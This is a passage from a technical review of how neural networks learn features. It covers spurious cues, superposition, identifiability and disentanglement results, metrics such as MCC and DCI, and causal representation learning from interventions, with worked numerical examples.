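Selection cannot recover a variable that none of the existing features carries. The remedy is to retrain the earlier layers on data where the simple cue fails. A variable can also be present without the model using it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a clothing classifier from which colour could still be read even though the colours had been assigned at random. This case is much easier to fix, since a new readout can bring an unused variable into use.

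### What decides which cue comes first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, followed a network as it trained on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. They fed it the bird and the background separately every few epochs, and its response to the background settled much faster. For an idealised network they prove that the background dominates early training if

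β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of images whose background agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the background needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. At α = 0.6 it must be five times as strong, and at α = 0.5 the condition can never hold.

The amount of training data also affects which features a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A predictor contributes L + N·D bits to that description, where L is the length of the predictor's own description, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits it needs per label compared with the best possible predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule has L = 100 and D = 0.2, while a shape rule has L = 1,100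 and D = 0. The colour rule gives the shorter description below 5,000 examples, and the shape rule does above that.

A test of this theory used coloured handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. With more data, the networks switched from colour to digit shape, as predicted. In another set-up, the images also carried small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but only within the training environments. There the networks used the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that each candidate predictor uses one sort of feature, but real networks switched gradually.

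Collecting more data of the same kind therefore helps against a crude shortcut but can hurt when the spurious cue is complicated and accurate. Scale alone may not bring out the causal feature.

The *optimiser*, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also affects the outcome. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. It used the digit-and-photograph images, in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71.0% and 84.7%. The low accuracy was therefore mostly due to the networks not using photograph features they had learned, though the gap between the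 optimisers suggests that Adam also encoded the photographs better.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that no optimiser is best for every dataset. The Muon optimiser equalises the size of its steps across the directions of each weight matrix, so it learns strong and weak features at the same time, while SGD learns them one after another, strongest first. The researchers added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that indicated its label, and tested on digits without the pixel. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that larger training steps also favour core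 features, across several datasets and optimisers.

Researchers built most of these datasets by hand. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier demonstrations used such data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition, and features are easier to identify in a constructed image. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before subtler statistics, but suggests that they may just be learning the most frequent patterns first, which in nature tend to be simple.

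### Mixed features and superposition

In the earlier example, the coordinates H1 and H2 each mixed a cause with an effect, and the right direction separated them. This worked because there were as many coordinates as variables. A network can also store more variables than it has coordinates by giving them directions that are not at right angles, which is called *superposition*.

Take three variables, the presence of a cow, a boat and a piano in a photograph, and a representation with only two coordinates. Give each variable a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the others:

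- cow: (1, 0)
- boat: (−0.5, 0.866)
- piano: (−0.5, −0.866)

The representation of a photograph is the sum of the directions for the things in it, each multiplied by its strength. To read off the cow's strength, the network takes a weighted sum of the representation's two coordinates, using the cow's direction as the weights. If the strengths are c, b and p, the result is c − b/2 − p/2 instead of c, because the directions are 120 degrees apart and the cosine of 120 degrees is −½.

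| In the photograph | Cow reading | Boat reading | Piano reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cow and boat | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overlap between the features for different objects does little harm if the objects rarely appear together, since setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer for any photograph with one object. But a cow next to a boat produces only half the usual cow reading. Adding a boat to the scene changes the cow feature without changing the cow, so the feature does not represent a variable that can change independently.

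A later step can sometimes undo the mixing. If strengths are never negative and at least one of the three objects is missing, each representation fits only one combination of strengths. For the cow and the boat, readings of 0.5 and 0.5 imply strengths of 1 and 1. But no method can distinguish a photograph of all three objects from a photograph of none, because both give (0, 0). Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features, also depend on few features being present at once.

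If we select features without unmixing them first, an ablation meant to test one variable can also alter another. For example, deleting the cow direction from the representation of a boat photograph lowers the boat reading from 1 to 0.75.

Mixing also makes whole representations hard to compare. Fazla and Hashemi found that pairs of Waterbirds photographs with very similar representations tended to share a background, even when the birds were quite different. This held both in a network trained on Waterbirds and in CLIP, a general-purpose image model. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to predict both the easy and the hard cue, and its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy cue alone. A similarity score can therefore reflect one dominant variable and miss another that is also represented.

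### Merged variables

Two variables that move together in the training data may end up in one feature. Suppose each has variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the network can store only one number. Their sum preserves (1 + ρ)/2 of the total variance. With ρ = 0.9 this is 95%, so a second number would add only 5%, and with ρ = 1 a second number would add nothing.

The loss becomes visible when shape and background no longer vary together. If the cow network keeps only the average of a shape score and a grass score, each either 0 or 1, a cow on pasture gives 1 and a camel on sand gives 0. That is enough to classify the usual training photographs. But a cow on sand and a camel on pasture both give 0.5, so no readout can tell them apart.

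Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with correlated features suggest that networks often keep one variable and suppress the other instead of blending them equally. They made 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and selected training sets in which two features were linked, so that every triangle was red, for example. Either feature predicted the label perfectly. When shape was linked with colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained networks and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape was linked with texture, shape was easier to decode. In untrained networks, colour was also the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, so decodability before training predicted which variable the network would keep.

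They also trained models to predict one feature, such as colour, and varied how often a second, such as shape, matched it. The second feature was usually no easier to decode than it was before training, until the match reached 90%, when it became slightly easier. This rise is hard to interpret because when the two features match that often, shape can be guessed fairly well from colour alone.

A selection step can separate merged variables only if the network's representation still encodes some difference between them. Even if a direction encodes that difference only weakly, examples in which the variables vary independently can reveal it. If no difference is encoded, selection cannot recover the variables any more than it can recover one missing from the representation, and only further training on data in which they vary independently will help.

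Even when two linked variables have separate features, the features' association with the label does not show which one to keep. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured this association by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It used one dataset of film posters and plots labelled by genre and two of actors expressing emotions, with features annotated as core or spurious. Several of the 20 groups of features with the highest mutual information were mostly spurious. In one of the emotion datasets, surface visual qualities were more informative about the label than small facial movements.

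Chung and colleagues computed these scores from annotations, not from learned features. But a learned feature that matched an annotated group perfectly would get the same score as the annotation, so ranking learned features by mutual information can put a spurious one at the top.

### Split variables

When many features each carry part of one variable, every one of them may look unimportant. Suppose a cause Z has variance 1, the outcome is Y = Z + noise, and ten coordinates each equal Z plus their own independent error of variance 1. One coordinate explains 50% of the variance of Z, all ten together explain 90.9%, and any nine explain 90%. Deleting a single coordinate therefore reduces the explained variance by only 0.9 percentage points, and a method that ranks coordinates by the effect of deleting them one at a time would discard all ten.

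Stability tests can also reject a coordinate even though Z is the true cause. Regressing Y on one coordinate gives a coefficient of v/(v + 1), where v is the variance of Z. This is 0.5 in an environment with v = 1 and 0.8 in one with v = 4, so the coordinate fails the test. The coefficient on the average of all ten coordinates is 10v/(10v + 1), which varies much less, from 0.91 to 0.98, but is still not stable.

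An experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues shows that training can produce several copies of a variable instead of one shared variable. The network had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to fixed output vectors. It had seven input sources, each with its own code for the four numbers, and seven outputs, all connected through one hidden layer. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. When trained with SGD, it also gave the right answers on the other 35, and its hidden layer used about four dimensions, as many as the task needs. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it learned the training pairings equally well but failed on the others, and its hidden layer used many more dimensions. Dragutinović and colleagues call this memorisation. The number was a single causal variable in the task, but the network trained with simplified Muon had learned it separately for different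 pairings.

A selection step can in principle repair a split by identifying the features that belong together and selecting them as a group, since together they still contain the information. This is easy when the features are noisy copies that rise and fall together, but harder when each responds only in its own context, as in the routing task, because no single example shows that they represent the same thing. Sparse autoencoders can also introduce new splits.

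### Inconsistent relations

Learned features can track their variables well and still misrepresent how those variables are related. Suppose that X1 has variance 1, X2 = X1 + noise, and Y = X2 + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. A regression of Y on X1 and X2 gives X1 a coefficient of 0, because X1 affects Y only through X2. If X2 is replaced with a learned feature that equals X2 plus an error of variance 0.2 (a correlation of 0.95 with X2), the coefficient on X1 becomes 0.17, because X1 helps correct the error. With enough data, a selection method would wrongly report X1 as a direct cause of Y.

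Wang and Boddeti, in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, looked for this kind of disagreement in images. They trained a separate network to predict each attribute and took the representation just before its last layer. They then applied a causal discovery tool, which they had trained on synthetic data, to pairs of these representations. The tool predicts that the first attribute causes the second, that the second causes the first, or that neither causes the other. *Causal consistency* is the share of subsets of the data for which this prediction matches the relation between the labels.

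Wang and Boddeti used three datasets: 3D Shapes, which contains 480,000 computer-generated scenes, and two collections of face photographs, CelebA and CASIA-WebFace. They drew labels, such as floor and wall colour in 3D Shapes, from their own causal model and then picked images that matched, so they knew the causal relations between the labels in advance. In most of these controlled tests, the relations between representations matched those between labels. They note in their slides that this consistency decreased in more complex scenarios, citing the results on faces. Overfitting also lowered it.

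Agreement was much lower on CASIA-WebFace without the controlled sampling. The labels suggested that smiling affects whether the eyes are visible, but only weakly. About 20% of the subsets of representations agreed with the labels, and the other 80% indicated no relation.

The tool's errors may account for part of that. It averaged about 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, on synthetic pairs generated by kinds of function it had not trained on, and Wang and Boddeti acknowledge that it does poorly when causal relations are weak. They also had to estimate the "true" relation between smiling and visible eyes from the labels, so the 20% comes from comparing one uncertain estimate with another.

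It is also unclear what a causal relation between two such representations would be. Separate networks compute them from the same photograph, so overwriting one leaves the other unchanged. The tool detects a statistical trace, such as an effect being easier to predict from its cause than the reverse. The experiment therefore tests only whether training preserves that trace, not whether the representations behave like causes and effects.

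A selection step may still find a useful predictor despite this kind of inconsistency, because each variable is present. But the inconsistency undermines any method that infers direct causes from the relations between features. More accurate features reduce the problem. A method that allows for errors in the features also helps, if we can estimate how large those errors are.

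## When learned features can be matched to causal variables

These mismatches could not occur if each coordinate of a representation equalled one causal variable, apart from a harmless change such as a different unit of measurement. Researchers have proved that some methods achieve this, but these proofs, called *identifiability* results, all depend on assumptions about how the data arose.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) starts from the strict definition of identifiability. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters, and it is identifiable if no two settings produce the same distribution. A coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ is identifiable, because enough flips reveal θ. Suppose instead that a computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution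 with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so μ = σ = 1 and μ = σ = 2 both give 84%. Because the two settings produce the same distribution, neither more flips nor a better algorithm can tell them apart.

For representations, the definition of identification has to allow some harmless ambiguity. An unknown function g, the *mixing*, turns the causal variables z into the observed data x = g(z), and an encoder f turns x into a representation, so h = f ∘ g maps the true variables to the representation. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) defines the variables as identified *up to* a class of functions if h belongs to that class, so a smaller class leaves less ambiguity.

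### What each grade of recovery permits

The table lists the usual grades from strongest to weakest, using the earlier example, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2.

| What remains unknown | Example | What selection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The order and scale of the coordinates | (−3·X2, 2·X1) | Choose single coordinates |
| The order, and an invertible function of each coordinate | (X2³, X1³) | Choose single coordinates, with tests that allow curves |
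| What happens inside each block of coordinates | One block for the animal, one for the background | Choose whole blocks |
| An invertible linear map | (H1, H2), the scaled sum and difference | Choose directions |

Selection still works when the order and scale of the learned features are unknown. Regressing Y on 2·X1 gives a coefficient of 0.5 in both environments, so invariant causal prediction still selects that coordinate. Someone still has to find out what the coordinate represents, because the theory does not establish this.

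A linear test can reject a true cause when the learned coordinate is an unknown nonlinear function of that cause. For example, if the coordinate is X1³, the coefficient from regressing Y on it is 0.132 in the environment with m = 1 and 0.086 in the one with m = 2, so the test rejects the coordinate. The average of Y given the coordinate is the coordinate's cube root in both environments, so a test that can fit curves would accept it.

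Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe block-level recovery as weaker but often more realistic. Suppose one block mixes the animal's shape and size, and another holds the grass and the light. Selection can keep the animal block and drop the other, which is enough for classifying cows, but it cannot keep shape and drop size. If a block contains both a cause and a spurious variable, selecting blocks does not separate them.

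If the learned features are an unknown linear map of the underlying variables, every coordinate may be a mixture of those variables, as H1 and H2 were. A selection method then has to search over directions in the feature space, which requires more varied environments.

### Rotating two Gaussian variables

With no assumptions beyond independence, even the linear grade is out of reach. The linear Gaussian case shows where the trouble starts. Let S1 describe the animal and S2 the background, and suppose for now that they are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by any angle θ:

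- U1 = cos θ · S1 + sin θ · S2
- U2 = −sin θ · S1 + cos θ · S2

1. U1 and U2 each have variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.
2. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0.
3. They are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The pair (U1, U2) therefore has exactly the same distribution as (S1, S2).
4. Suppose the observed data are x = A·S for some matrix A. If R is the rotation, then S = RᵀU and x = (ARᵀ)·U. A model with the matrix ARᵀ and the variables U produces the same data distribution as the true one.

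At a rotation of 45 degrees, U1 and U2 each mix animal and background equally, and no amount of data can rule them out. Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a counting argument. The distribution of Gaussian data depends only on its means and covariances. Ten observed variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, too few to determine the 100 unknown entries of a ten-by-ten mixing matrix.

Linear mixing is much less of a problem if the variables are not Gaussian. Let S1 and S2 be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so their joint distribution fills a square. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The rotated variables U1 and U2 are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because U2 must be 0 whenever U1 takes its largest value. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for independent directions, so it can find the original axes, up to order and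 scale.

This approach fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Darmois published in 1952. It starts with any feature of the photographs, such as the amount of green, and some second measurement. For each photograph, it computes the share of equally green photographs whose second measurement is lower. At every level of green this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of green. Green and this share together preserve all the information in the original two measurements. The construction also works if the first feature is green plus twice the shape score, or anything else, so independence gives no reason to prefer one feature to another. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function.

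### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

In a *disentangled* representation, each coordinate tracks one underlying factor and no other. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that networks cannot learn such representations from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the method and the data. For some years, many researchers had hoped that unlabelled images would be enough. Given any two or more independent variables with a probability density, the paper constructs infinitely many invertible functions that leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one.

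The construction extends the Gaussian rotation to other distributions:

1. Replace each variable's value by the probability of a lower value. The results are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard normal one.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

For example, suppose two uniform variables have values 0.5 and 0.9, and the rotation is 45 degrees. Step 2 gives 0 and 1.28, step 3 gives 0.91 and 0.91, and step 4 gives 0.82 and 0.82. If the first variable rises to 0.9 and the second stays at 0.9, the new values are 0.97 and 0.50. Changing one true variable changes both new ones, even though the new pair is also uniform and independent.

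Suppose that some method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of the photographs. The same photographs could also have been generated from the entangled variables, by a mixing function that first undoes the scrambling. Because the method uses only the photographs, it would return the same representation in either case, and it would be wrong in one of them. Locatello and colleagues accept that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, but they argue that researchers should state what structure they rely on.

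### The beta-VAE objective

The theorem was aimed at a family of methods built on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image x into a normal distribution for each coordinate, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from a random draw z. The best-known variant is the beta-VAE of Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, whose training maximises the average over images of

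E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the distance between the encoder's distributions q(z | x) and a fixed *prior* p(z), whose coordinates are independent standard normals. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE, and β is set above 1 to encourage disentanglement.

For a single coordinate, the distance is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a distance of 0 and carries no information. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds 2.31 to the loss, or 9.23 with β = 4, so using it lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that β limits how much information the coordinates can carry and encourages them to be independent. Researchers hoped this pressure would lead a network to give each factor its own coordinate.

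A VAE's objective can distinguish a disentangled solution from a rotated one, even though rotating the coordinates leaves the prior unchanged and the decoder can undo the rotation. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) attributes this to the encoder, which can express only independent noise in each coordinate. Suppose that for some image the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one coordinate and 0.5 in another. After a 45-degree rotation the two noises have a covariance of 0.12, which the encoder cannot represent, so the rotated solution does worse on the objective. Rotation leaves the objective unchanged only if the coordinates have equal noise. The choice of encoder is thus an assumption that favours some axes, and it helps only if those are the axes of the real factors.

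### Training scores and random seeds

Locatello and colleagues then trained the beta-VAE and five related methods on seven image datasets with known factors, using six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same architecture and ten coordinates. They used the known factors to compute six disentanglement scores for each model.

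On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

Without labels, a user would need another way to identify the runs that happened to disentangle well. Reconstruction error, the size of the penalty term and similar training scores had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings transfer. They chose the setting that did best by one disentanglement score on one dataset, then compared it with a randomly chosen model under a different seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

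| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same disentanglement score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different disentanglement score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Reusing a setting on a new dataset is therefore only slightly better than guessing, and users would need help choosing a setting when the new dataset has no labels.

The experiment does not directly confirm the theorem, since the encoder's noise already breaks the symmetry that the theorem exploits. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* suggests other reasons for the variation between seeds, including runs that stop at worse solutions, small datasets, and scores that are sensitive to harmless changes. Users face the same problem whichever reason is right, and it persists in newer work. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained each model with ten seeds, got markedly different encodings, and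 reported results for the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. Locatello and colleagues' results suggest that low reconstruction error is a poor guide to disentanglement.

They also found no reliable sign that more disentangled models needed fewer labelled examples for a later prediction task. They advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

### Independent factors and causal variables

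Disentanglement research usually assumes that the underlying factors are independent, but causal variables often affect one another. Li and colleagues define the goal of *causal representation learning* as recovering variables that follow a structural causal model and generate the data through an unknown mixing. A method that forces its coordinates to be independent cannot recover these variables if they are correlated.

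Suppose A scores the animal from camel-like to cow-like, and the greenness of the background is G = 0.8·A + 0.6·N, where A and N are independent with variance 1. The correct answer is (A, G), which have a correlation of 0.8, but a method that looks for independence could return (A, N). N = (G − 0.8·A)/0.6 measures how much greener the background is than usual for that animal. For the same background, G = 0, N is −1.33 for a cow with A = 1 and 1.33 for a camel with A = −1. N is therefore not a background variable, and setting it to a chosen value requires knowing which animal is in the picture.

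Non-Gaussian variables do not solve this problem. If the pixels are a linear mixture of A and G, they are also a linear mixture of A and N, and ICA returns A and N. The photographs alone do not show that G, rather than N, is the quantity someone could change by itself. Extra evidence, such as interventions, is needed to distinguish G from N. If the variables are already columns in a table, ICA again recovers the noise terms. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain how assuming a graph without cycles then determines which noise term belongs to which column, and so which way the arrows point.

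Even the number of causal variables can be unclear. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. An engineer can measure all four separately, but the temperature sets the resistance, and the resistance and current set the voltage, so only two can vary freely. The researchers consider it equally valid to represent all four variables or just temperature and current, and say the choice depends on the task.

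### Scoring the match

Researchers who know the true variables, usually because they generated the data, can score how well a representation matches them. To compute the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), they pair each true variable with a different coordinate of the representation, choosing the pairs that give the highest average absolute correlation. The MCC is that average, and it is 1 if every variable has a coordinate that is a rescaled copy of it.

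The *disentanglement-completeness-informativeness* (DCI) scores begin with a model that predicts each true variable from all the coordinates and records how much each coordinate matters.

- *Disentanglement* is high if each coordinate matters for only one variable.
- *Completeness* is high if each variable depends on only one coordinate.
- *Informativeness* is the accuracy of the predictions.

The first two each equal 1 minus an entropy that is 0 when all the importance falls in one place and 1 when it is spread evenly.

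MCC and DCI disentanglement can give nearly opposite scores to the same representation. Let Z1 and Z2 have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and let the representation be U1 = Z1 + 0.8·Z2 and U2 = 0.8·Z1 + Z2. The correlation between U1 and Z1 is 1.72/1.755 = 0.98, and U2 and Z2 have the same correlation, so the MCC is 0.98. For DCI, the exact prediction of Z1 is 2.78·U1 − 2.22·U2, and that of Z2 is 2.78·U2 − 2.22·U1. If the sizes of these weights measure importance, 56% of U1's importance goes to Z1 and 44% to Z2, with the percentages reversed for U2. Each split has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and disentanglement is one minus the entropy, or 0.01.

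| Representation | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| U1 and U2, with correlation 0.9 between Z1 and Z2 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| U1 and U2, with Z1 and Z2 uncorrelated | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Two independent angles, each stored as a sine and a cosine | 0.78 | 1 |

The low DCI score is the better guide for selecting a single coordinate, because both coordinates are mixtures. The scores reverse for the angles, such as the direction a cow faces. Each coordinate depends on only one angle, so disentanglement is perfect, but an angle between −180 and 180 degrees has a correlation of only 0.78 with its sine. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in constructed representations. As the number of coordinates per variable rose from two to ten, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.

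They report that the MCC failed in other ways. It was 1 for an encoder that kept only one of ten variables, because the score ignores variables without a partner. It was 0.83 for pure noise in a test with half as many coordinates as examples, because with so few examples per coordinate, some coordinate will correlate with each variable by chance. They recommend reporting a random representation's score alongside the learned representation's.

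Even scores meant to measure the same thing can rank models differently. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of Locatello and colleagues' study, shows two models that look about equally disentangled. The first model scores higher on the gap between each factor's best and second-best coordinates (0.66 versus 0.33) but lower on DCI disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94).

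It helps to match the score to the grade of recovery that the theory guarantees. A third score, R², measures how much of the variance in the true variables a map fitted to the representation can explain. When the fitted map is linear, R² suits recovery up to a linear map, and it equals 1 for U1 and U2. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses the MCC to test recovery of single variables and R² after alignment to test recovery of a subspace.

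### Assumptions that rescue identifiability

In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduce many identifiability proofs to asking whether a change to the hidden variables, such as a rotation, could go undetected. A change goes undetected only if some permitted mixing function can compensate for it and the changed variables still have permitted distributions under every observed condition. The Gaussian rotation meets both requirements, and useful assumptions make it fail at least one.

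*Side information* makes the check on distributions stricter. Suppose the data come in two labelled segments, and S1 and S2 are independent normal variables in both, with variances 1 and 1 in the first segment and 4 and 1 in the second. A 45-degree rotation still gives independent variables in the first segment, but the rotated variables have covariance −1.5 in the second. Only the variables along the original axes are independent in both segments.

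Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch how this idea extends to nonlinear mixing. In each segment, the log density of the data is a sum of one term per hidden variable, plus a term for how the mixing stretches space. The stretching term is the same in every segment, so subtracting the first segment's equation from the others removes it and leaves a set of linear equations. With more segments than variables, and enough variation between segments, these equations determine a function of each variable up to a linear map, which linear ICA can then remove. This recovers the variables up to order and a separate function of each, though in the simplest models only their squares can be recovered.

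The label can be a segment of time or, in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), any other observed variable that affects the hidden ones strongly and in diverse ways. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) conditions a VAE's prior on such a variable, and attributes the non-identifiability of earlier VAEs to priors that lack one. Even without labels, a time series can help identify the hidden variables if each one depends on its own past.

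These theorems require the hidden variables to be independent within each segment. Using the country as the label for the cow photographs does not meet this condition, because cows stand mostly on grass in both countries.

*Sparsity* assumptions limit the connections instead. Suppose S1 affects only the first two of four measurements and S2 only the last two. The mixing matrix then has four zeros among its eight entries, but after a 45-degree rotation it has none. Choosing the matrix with the most zeros therefore recovers the original axes, even for Gaussian variables. Other versions assume that few hidden variables affect one another. Whether either assumption is plausible depends on the data. In photographs, for example, an animal can appear anywhere, so it has no fixed set of pixels.

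*Restricted mixing* rules out mixing functions that could offset a change in the variables. The oldest example is linear mixing of non-Gaussian variables, and Hyvärinen and colleagues also list results for piecewise linear functions. A restriction can easily be too strong. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that a smooth mixing function whose matrix of derivatives is orthogonal everywhere must be linear apart from a constant shift, so this restriction excludes every nonlinear case. Li and colleagues describe a milder restriction, in which the observation is a sum of parts, each generated by its own block of variables.

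A good fit to the data cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because an unrestricted model with entangled variables would fit equally well. On the CausalVerse benchmark, Li and colleagues combined several constraints of this kind with different training tasks, such as reconstructing an image or predicting its masked parts. How much a constraint helped depended strongly on the task.

### Concepts in language models

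Language models are trained with a great deal of side information, since every context comes with the *token* (a word or piece of a word) that follows it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask whether this is enough to recover the concepts behind a text. They assume that hidden concepts with discrete values generate both the context x and the next token. These concepts may cause one another in any pattern without cycles.

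A language model's probability for a token depends on the product of its representation f(x) and a vector of weights for that token. Liu and colleagues set this equal to the true probability, which is a sum over all combinations of concept values. They take logarithms and subtract the equation for a reference token, which removes the normalising term. If the weight vectors are diverse enough, the resulting equations can be solved for the representation:

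f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b.

The vector in brackets has one entry for every combination c of concept values, and A and b do not depend on the text. The theorem also requires that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, that the concepts' probabilities change little from one reference token to another, and that training has found the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 model families.

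This is weaker than recovery up to an invertible linear map. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 combinations, so a representation with 4,096 coordinates has fewer entries than the vector in brackets, and A cannot be invertible. If the concepts are independent of one another given the text, however, the formula reduces to a sum of directions, one per concept, each weighted by the log-odds that the concept is present. A linear readout can then recover every concept's log-odds, provided that none of the directions is a linear combination of the others.

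Even then, the readout recovers only how strongly the text suggests a concept. Causes and spurious concepts are equally recoverable, and the theorem does not determine which concepts cause which. It does give a reason to search over directions rather than single coordinates when selecting features.

The same scoring problems arise when checking recovery in a real model. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate representations of 4,096 coordinates on a few hundred examples, where the MCC is high even for noise. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reduces the risk by picking the best feature for each concept on one dataset and measuring its correlation on another, in which the concepts are uncorrelated. Using a second dataset in this way lowers the MCC of the mixed pair U1 and U2 from 0.98 to 0.78.

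## Learning causal variables from interventions, environments and paired data

Causal representation learning first tries to recover the causal variables, so that a classical selection method can then choose among them. For the cow photographs, these variables are the animal score A and the greenness of the background G. Photographs from a single source do not determine them, so researchers compare data from several conditions, in which one part of the process that generates the data changes and the rest stays the same.

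The formal setup has three parts.

- *Hidden variables.* The causal variables Z = (Z1, …, Zn) follow a structural causal model with an acyclic graph. Their joint density is a product with one factor per variable, p(z) = ∏ p(z_i | parents of z_i).
- *Mixing.* The data are X = g(Z), as before. The unknown g is the same in every condition and never gives the same X for two different values of Z.
- *Conditions.* Each dataset comes from the same model after an intervention on some of the variables. An intervention on Z_j replaces only the factor for Z_j.

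The goal is to learn an encoder that recovers Z from X, and usually the graph as well. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in this general setting, interventions cannot determine the order of the variables or distinguish each variable from an invertible function of it. For example, an animal score and its cube are equally good answers, because for every intervention on one there is an equally simple intervention on the other that produces the same photographs.

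X can be a trained network's representation instead of pixels, in which case g maps the causal variables to the representation's coordinates. Linear mixing is implausible for pixels but less so for some representations. In Liu and colleagues' theorem about language models, for instance, the representation is a linear function of the log-probabilities of concepts. However, the mixing is invertible only if the network has kept all the causal variables, and simplicity bias can make it drop some.

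### Separating the animal from the background

Two variables and a linear mixing are enough to see how interventions help. As before, A has variance 1 and G = 0.8·A + 0.6·N, where N is independent noise with variance 1. Suppose that the learner sees only P = A + G and Q = A − G, and has three sets of photographs:

1. *Ordinary photographs.*
2. *Varied animals.* The photographer seeks out extreme cows and camels, so A has variance 4. Each animal still stands on its usual sort of ground.
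3. *Random backgrounds.* The photographer puts each animal on ground chosen at random, so G is independent of A, with variance 1.

| Dataset | Variance of P | Variance of Q | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Varied animals | 13.32 | 0.52 | 1.08 |
| Random backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If all the variables are normal, the log density of an ordinary photograph is a constant minus ½A² minus ½N². With varied animals, it is another constant minus ⅛A² minus ½N². Subtracting the first from the second leaves ⅜A² plus a constant. The N² terms cancel because only the equation for A changed.

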